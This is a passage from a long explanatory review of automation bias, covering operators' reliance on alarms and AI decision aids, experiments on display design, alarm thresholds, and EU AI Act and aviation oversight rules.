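In July 2010, operators at a pipeline control room in Edmonton, Canada, made the opposite mistake and dismissed correct alarms. An oil pipeline owned by Enbridge ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. The pressure fell and the leak-detection software raised alarms. The staff attributed these to column separation, a pocket of vapour that can form when pressure drops and trigger the same alarms without a leak.

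They restarted the pipeline twice the next morning. Far more oil went in than came out, but the staff thought the excess was filling the vapour pocket. Company rules required them to stop if they could not resolve a column separation within ten minutes, but they went on for much longer. According to the NTSB, the two restarts accounted for about 81 percent of the roughly 840,000 gallons of oil released. The control room learned of the rupture from an outside caller, more than 17 hours after it happened.

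This was disuse of the alarms, not automation bias. The analyst responsible for the leak-detection software had also told the operators that column separation was the cause. They accepted this wrong diagnosis and interpreted later readings to fit it, much as an operator might after a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid.

Here too, hindsight makes the right choice look easier than it was. Column separation was a familiar problem and was likely during a planned shutdown. An operator who treated every such alarm as a leak would have stopped this leak, but would also have shut down the pipeline for many harmless vapour pockets. The breach of the ten-minute rule is easier to criticise fairly, because the company had set that limit before anyone knew the outcome.

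The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX do not belong with these cases, because the pilots were fighting an automatic action rather than accepting a recommendation. Software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated a stall. Van Paassen and colleagues note that the sensor failures also set off many other alarms, which the pilots had to sort out at the same time. Counting such crashes as automation bias would exaggerate how often people defer to advice and distract from the failure of the automation itself.

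### Security operations centres

Analysts in security operations centres watch an organisation's networks for signs of attack. Software collects and ranks alerts and increasingly recommends a response, so the work is much like monitoring a plant, but with far more frequent alerts.

The professional association ISC2 surveyed 856 cybersecurity professionals who work with AI, and 89 percent had experienced AI recommendations that led to incorrect outcomes at their organisations (Sivesind, 2026, *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*). This figure counts people who have seen at least one bad outcome, so it doesn't measure how often recommendations are wrong or how often analysts follow the wrong ones.

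The difference can be very large. If each recommendation independently has a probability *q* of leading to a bad outcome, the chance of seeing at least one among *n* recommendations is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

This reaches 89 percent when *q* is about 10 percent for someone who has seen 20 recommendations, but when *q* is only about 0.2 percent for someone who has seen 1,000. The survey result is therefore compatible with an aid that causes trouble once in ten recommendations or only once in about 450.

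A bad outcome may have causes other than automation bias. The software may have acted by itself, or the analyst may have had no way of knowing that its advice was wrong. Survey answers can also miss the most serious omission errors. If the AI ranks a real attack as harmless and the analyst closes the alert, people may not discover the mistake for months, if ever.

Sixty-five percent of respondents reported spending more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63 percent reported spending more time reviewing the AI's output. This suggests that security staff don't simply accept whatever the software recommends. But time spent checking is a poor measure of how well people check. The AutoCAMS students, for example, opened the right readings and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

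Checking AI output may itself be stressful. AI had reduced stress for 48 percent of respondents and increased it for 32 percent, and those with more stress were more likely to spend their time validating its output. Half of the respondents' organisations held the human decision-maker accountable for a security failure caused by an AI mistake, while in about 18 percent it was unclear who was responsible. Sivesind adds that many practitioners feel pressure to act on AI output without fully understanding its logic. Participants in the accountability experiments could check the gauges. Holding analysts responsible is unlikely to help much if they have neither the time nor the information to make a similar check.

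Researchers could measure these errors directly during the mock attacks that many organisations already stage to test their defences, because the true cause of each alert is known. They could have the AI wrongly rank some alerts as harmless, then compare how often analysts close those alerts with and without the ranking. They would also need to include correct rankings and false alarms, to identify analysts who escalate everything.

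## What the evidence supports in the design of decision support

An analyst who has neither the time nor the information to check an aid's advice cannot avoid its errors by being more careful. Designers can help, because they decide what the aid shows and when. For the cooling circuit, they must choose whether the aid recommends closing the valve or only reports a leak, and how abnormal the readings must be before it sounds an alarm. Researchers have tested most of these choices, but often in only one or two small experiments.

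### Reporting a problem or recommending a response

A status display describes the situation, while a command display recommends what to do. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested both on 27 pilots: nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, 16 of them with ice on either the wings or the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the tail). Ice in either place can cause a stall, but pilots recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tailplane stall by raising it.

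Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who describe the wider project to build the icing aid, report that the aid's information was right 70 percent of the time. The simulator also reproduced the shaking a pilot would feel in the airframe or controls, so pilots had some evidence of their own about where the ice was.

Pilots without an aid stalled in 30 percent of icing encounters. Those with an aid stalled in 18 percent when it was accurate and 89 percent when it was not. At 70 percent reliability, the average stall rate with an aid is about 39 percent, which is worse than with no aid. The aid would have had to be right about 83 percent of the time to break even, assuming that the encounters on which it was wrong were no harder than the others.

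Manzey and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to pilots who followed the aid even though the movements they felt contradicted it. These pilots may have had little practice at diagnosing ice by feel. Bragg's team surveyed 386 regional airline pilots and found that 93 percent relied mainly on looking for ice, but pilots cannot always see the tailplane.

Wrong information did more harm with the command display than with the status display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But a later replication attempt found no difference between the two displays. The first AutoCAMS experiment also found no more commission errors when the aid recommended or carried out the repair as well.

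A military targeting experiment that Rovira and colleagues published in 2007 agrees better with the original result. Participants made the right decision 89 percent of the time without an aid and 70 percent of the time with wrong advice. Their accuracy fell most when the aid recommended one decision as the best, and less when it only organised the information.

The 2014 analysis of 18 studies behind the lumberjack model seems to support status displays more firmly. The more of the work an aid did, the better routine performance usually was (average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but the worse people coped when the aid broke down and they had to take over by hand (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger in the six studies that compared aids that only analysed information with aids that also chose or carried out actions (0.68 and −0.90).

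The −0.90 is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Only two of the six studies appear to have measured how people coped after a breakdown, and both used AutoCAMS. They measured how well people worked once the aid had gone, not how they handled wrong advice. The analysis counted commission errors as a sign of poor situation awareness, and the correlation for situation awareness was only −0.29 across 11 studies. The results are a good reason to let operators keep choosing actions if they may have to work without the aid. They provide less evidence on whether recommendations cause commission errors. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system.

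More automation can make people check more. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues with a simulated life-support system, one aid carried out its repair unless the participant vetoed it. People with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended a repair. However, the veto had a time limit, so the two groups worked under different time pressure.

#### Recent comparisons with clinicians and pilots

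*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested a similar choice with clinicians trained in emergency trauma care, who watched 12 simulated cases and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no support. In others a display highlighted abnormal findings, and in the rest it also made recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong.

| Comparison | Odds of a correct decision | 95 percent confidence interval |
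|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendations, against no support | 1.80 times as high | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information only, against no support | 1.26 times as high | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations, against information only | 1.44 times as high | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The last row, which compares the two displays directly, is inconclusive, so these results do not establish that the recommendations made the display useful.

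Wrong recommendations had no detectable effect on accuracy, although only about 100 decisions included one. This may be because the recommendations appeared at the end of each case, and in about half of all decisions the clinicians had chosen an answer before they heard the examination findings. They changed their first answers only 11 percent of the time. But if they mostly ignored the recommendations, it is hard to see why recommendations would have helped them.

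Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested a different kind of status display with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose another airport when they could not reach their destination. One version of the system recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. Another made no recommendations but marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. A third combined the two, and a fourth had no AI.

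The continuous hints helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and pilots accepted them more readily than recommendations. Pilots decided faster when they had both hints and recommendations. A pilot who has followed conditions at the nearby airports already has some idea of where to go when the recommendation arrives. The equivalent for the cooling circuit would be to show the pressure ahead of the filter rising over the days before it reaches the alarm limit. The drawback is that operators would have one more display to watch during quiet periods, and they may ignore it if they are busy.

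The choice between a command display and a status display depends mostly on how much time operators have. Bragg and colleagues suggest a command display when pilots must respond at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They prefer a status display when there is time to think or when a wrong action would be very serious. This advice is sensible, but it is based more on reasoning than on experiments that varied the urgency.

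### Showing how sure the aid is

An operator who knows only that an aid is right 88 percent of the time doesn't know which of its diagnoses to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing the aid's confidence in each case helps. Thirty instructor pilots flew 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid. Half knew only its overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates stalled significantly less often and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to change their response to the ice when the first one did not work.

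An aid's confidence labels are useful only if they separate good advice from bad. Suppose the cooling-circuit aid makes 100 diagnoses and 12 are wrong. It labels 20 of them "uncertain", including 10 of the 12 errors. An operator who checks only those 20 can catch 10 errors with a fifth of the work of checking all 100. If only 2 of the errors carry the label, the same operator misses the other 10, and the lack of a label may make those diagnoses seem more reliable than they are.

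Zhang and colleagues point out that well-calibrated confidence, which matches how often the aid is right, is often hard to achieve because AI models can be wrong with high confidence. The benefit is also less consistent in other tasks. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier work in which showing a model's confidence helped people adjust their trust but did not by itself improve their joint decisions with the model. It also cites a study in which people decided more accurately when the AI appeared more confident than it was. Exaggerating confidence might raise average accuracy if people were ignoring good advice, but at a console it would also make wrong diagnoses more persuasive.

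In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, the system's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. Designers should therefore test the console with and without a confidence display, on the operators who will use it. The icing experiment is encouraging, but its two groups had only 15 pilots each.

### Making the evidence easier to check

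If operators skip checks because checking takes time, placing the raw readings beside the advice should help. A diagnosis of a leak could appear next to the tank level, so the operator sees both at a glance. This makes checking faster but doesn't guarantee that the operator takes in the reading. Many AutoCAMS students opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

The icing interface could surround the affected reading with a strip to draw the pilot's attention to it. For a diagnosis, a designer could also show what each reading should be if the aid is right, as in "leak: level should be falling; level steady". The AutoCAMS experiments did not test such a layout. It would work only if a fault in the aid could not also affect the level sensor. The second display on the *Royal Majesty* lacked this independence.

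Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, varied how much a dashboard summarised information about job applicants. Participants chose applicants with the help of recommendations that could be wrong, and those who checked more chose better. Participants with highly summarised data spent less time on the part of the dashboard that showed it. Kupfer and colleagues recommend less summarised data for this reason, but people naturally spend less time on a shorter summary, and the finding doesn't show that summaries led to worse choices.

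#### Explanations

An explanation can save the operator from searching for the relevant evidence, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people first answered alone, then saw an AI system's prediction, then its explanation. The explanations raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without improving accuracy. This is a poor result for a console, because operators who become more confident but no more accurate have less reason to look again.

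*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared three groups totalling about 200 people. The AI explained its verdict to one group, explained its uncertainty to another and gave the third no explanation. The groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were or how much they said they relied on the AI. But people can misjudge their own reliance, so their behaviour may still have differed.

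Some explanations do help. In the experiment by Tatasciore and Loft described earlier, more information about the aid's reasoning improved accuracy. *AI, Take the Wheel* reviews evidence that explanations improve reliance more when they show where and why the AI might fail. For the cooling circuit, "leak, because the tank level is falling" is better than a general account of how the software works, because the operator can check the tank level.

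### Making operators judge for themselves

A more forceful approach is to withhold the advice until the operator has recorded a judgement. Zhang and colleagues review several such methods, including a compulsory wait, and conclude that they are effective but make systems less pleasant to use. These methods also leave people without help while they form their own view.

Part of the benefit probably comes from people committing to an answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in a person's first answer cut the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42 percent. Confidence therefore helps people keep correct answers, but it also makes their errors harder to correct.

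At a console, the aid could sound the alarm and show the readings at once, but hold back its diagnosis until the operator has recorded one. The delay is worthwhile only if the aid is wrong often enough. Suppose recording a diagnosis takes 20 seconds, following a wrong one closes a valve unnecessarily and wastes three hours, and waiting reduces the share of wrong diagnoses that operators follow from 40 to 20 percent. If the aid misdiagnoses one fault in 50, waiting saves about 43 seconds per fault on average, more than the 20 seconds it adds. If the aid misdiagnoses one in 200, waiting saves only about 11 seconds. The calculation counts only time, so it doesn't apply to faults that do serious damage within those 20 seconds. The aid should show its advice on such faults immediately.

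Another approach is to plant test failures during live operation. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. For the cooling circuit, the software could occasionally simulate a blocked filter, report it as a leak, and intercept the operator's command before it reaches the valve.

The AutoCAMS experiments on early failures give some reason to expect that planting failures would help, and suggest that each kind of failure needs its own tests. But those experiments lasted hours, and operators who meet planted failures for months may learn to recognise them. They may also mistake a real emergency for a drill. That risk is serious enough that a plant should first try the method in a simulator. A simpler step is to tell people plainly that the aid makes mistakes. In Kupfer's experiment this increased checking, but stressing people's responsibility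 for the decision did not.

### AI support in a simulated control room

A recent experiment tested an AI aid in conditions much closer to the cooling circuit than most of the studies above. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students. According to *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a later analysis of the same experiment, they worked in four groups of 23:

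| Group | Alarms | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not prioritised | On paper |
| 2 | Prioritised by colour | On paper |
| 3 | Prioritised by colour | On screen |
| 4 | Prioritised by colour | On screen, with AI suggestions |

Each participant trained for an hour and then dealt with three increasingly difficult faults. The last combined a failed temperature controller with a failed cooling-water control.

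Many people in the fourth group ignored the AI and followed the ordinary procedures on the screen. Some used it only when they did not have time to work through a procedure. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. Several did not immediately notice its suggestions, and others skipped important steps. Duplicated guidance seems to have been one cause of this disuse. Designers who add AI advice to existing procedures should therefore make clear which step each suggestion corresponds to.

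Simpler design choices also mattered. People without prioritised alarms took longer to react and had to find the critical alarm by trial and error. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button by mistake because it was the same blue as the button for closing a window. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to deal only with the reactor alarm, but none managed to leave the other alarms alone.

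The researchers describe these behaviours without giving counts, and they do not report planting wrong advice, so the experiment provides no commission error rate. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (2024), a companion paper by the same team, reports participants' ratings and leaves analysis of their performance for later. People with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated their procedures slightly higher than the other groups did, so participants did not see the AI version as an obvious improvement.

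### Setting the alarm threshold

Lowering an alarm's threshold means fewer missed faults but more false alarms. Suppose the aid calculates a leak score about once an hour, or 10,000 times a year, and 10 of those checks each fall during a different leak. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 when there is no leak and 4 when there is one.

| Alarm sounds above | Leaks missed per year | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
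|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 13 | 38% |
| 2.5 | 0.7 | 62 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 227 | 4% |

Even this very good detector produces mostly false alarms, because leaks are so rare. If operators always responded the same way, the best threshold would depend only on costs. Lowering it from 3 to 2 prevents about 1.4 missed leaks and adds about 214 false alarms, so the change would be worthwhile if a missed leak costs more than about 157 false alarms.

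Operators do not respond in the same way, however. Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that false alarms should make them slower to act on an alarm, and misses should make them less willing to treat silence as an all-clear. With the threshold at 2, an operator who silenced one alarm in seven without looking would miss about 1.4 of the leaks the aid had flagged, which would cancel the whole benefit of the lower threshold. With the threshold at 3, an operator who knows that the aid misses leaks might watch the tank level more closely and catch some of them, leaving less time for other work. Operators probably learn about false alarms much faster than about misses, because they deal with every false alarm but may never hear of a small leak that nobody noticed.

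There is little evidence on whether automation's misses or its false alarms do more harm. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, and did worse when the automation was imperfect. They did worse with automation prone to misses than with automation prone to false alarms, but the difference was marginal and is a poor basis for choosing a threshold.

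A likelihood alarm uses more than one threshold, giving a caution for a possible fault and a full alarm for a probable one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit traffic warnings, calls for more research on the benefits of likelihood alarms. In the leak example, a full alarm above 3 and a caution between 2 and 3 would keep full alarms believable. But fewer than one caution in 100 would signal a real leak, so operators would soon learn to ignore cautions. A better detector, such as one that also used the pressure reading, would reduce both false alarms and missed leaks.

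### When an aid is worth having

These choices all trade the benefit of good advice against the harm of bad advice. Let *p* be the share of events on which the aid is wrong, *g* the average number of errors that good advice prevents per event, and *h* the average number that bad advice adds. Let *k* be how costly an error caused by bad advice is, compared with one that good advice prevents. The aid is worth having if

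(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *h* × *k*

In Skitka's gauge experiment, *p* was 0.12, *g* was 0.127 and *h* was 0.516. The left side is then 0.112 and the right side 0.062 × *k*, so the aid was worth having only if *k* was below about 1.8. Every error in that simulation counted equally, so *k* was 1 and the aid was worth having. The same aid would not be worth having at the cooling circuit if a wrongly closed valve wasted three hours and a good alert saved only 30 minutes, because *k* would then be 6.

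The same condition gives the largest share of errors that a designer can accept, *g* / (*g* + *h* × *k*). With the gauge figures, it falls quickly as bad advice becomes more costly:

| Relative cost of bad advice (*k*) | Largest acceptable share of errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 0.25% |

Designers can also use the rule to compare designs. If a status display halved the harm from wrong diagnoses without reducing the benefit of right ones, the acceptable *k* in the gauge experiment would double to 3.6. If it also reduced the benefit by a third, the limit would be 2.4, still above the original 1.8. For the icing aid, with *p* at 0.30, *g* at 0.12 and *h* at 0.59, the limit is about 0.5. The aid would have been worth having only if the stalls it caused were less than half as serious as those it prevented.

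Like the earlier break-even figures, the rule assumes that *g* and *h* stay the same when *p* changes. It also assumes that the aid is no more likely to be wrong about serious faults than about minor ones. The rule uses the same *h* and *k* for missed alerts and wrong instructions, but a designer can account for the difference by giving each type of error its own term. The designer would also need to subtract the time spent checking the aid from the left side.

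The rule also doesn't account for operators losing skill after years with the aid, or for a rare disaster that a plant would pay more than its average cost to avoid. Most importantly, *g* and *h* come from students working on a simplified task. A plant should measure both with its own operators by having them diagnose simulated faults with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice.

### What regulators ask for

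Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override its output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

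Providers do not have to comply with the high-risk duties yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An aid that protects the cooling of a power station might therefore count as high-risk, while the same software in a private factory might not.

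Awareness alone is a weak remedy. The airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning knew that the warning alone was not enough. A provider who met Article 14 with a paragraph in the manual would probably change little. Showing the contrary readings beside the advice would at least make checking easier. Kupfer and colleagues argue that oversight must mean actively assessing the system's output, not just passively approving it.

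For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification is important because, in Skitka's experiment, adding a busy second person who saw the same alerts did not reduce errors.

Operators who are allowed to override an aid may also hesitate to do so if they fear the consequences. Clinicians interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* worried about their legal position if they disagreed with a recommendation that was in the patient's record. Employers can reduce this pressure by recording operators' reasons for following the aid as well as for overriding it.

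Aviation rules are more specific about alarms. Section 25.1322 of the US airworthiness standards for large aircraft requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify a problem and decide what to do, if anything. Manufacturers must also minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. If a faulty alerting system gives warnings that interfere with safe flight, the crew must have a way to silence them that they could not use by reflex.
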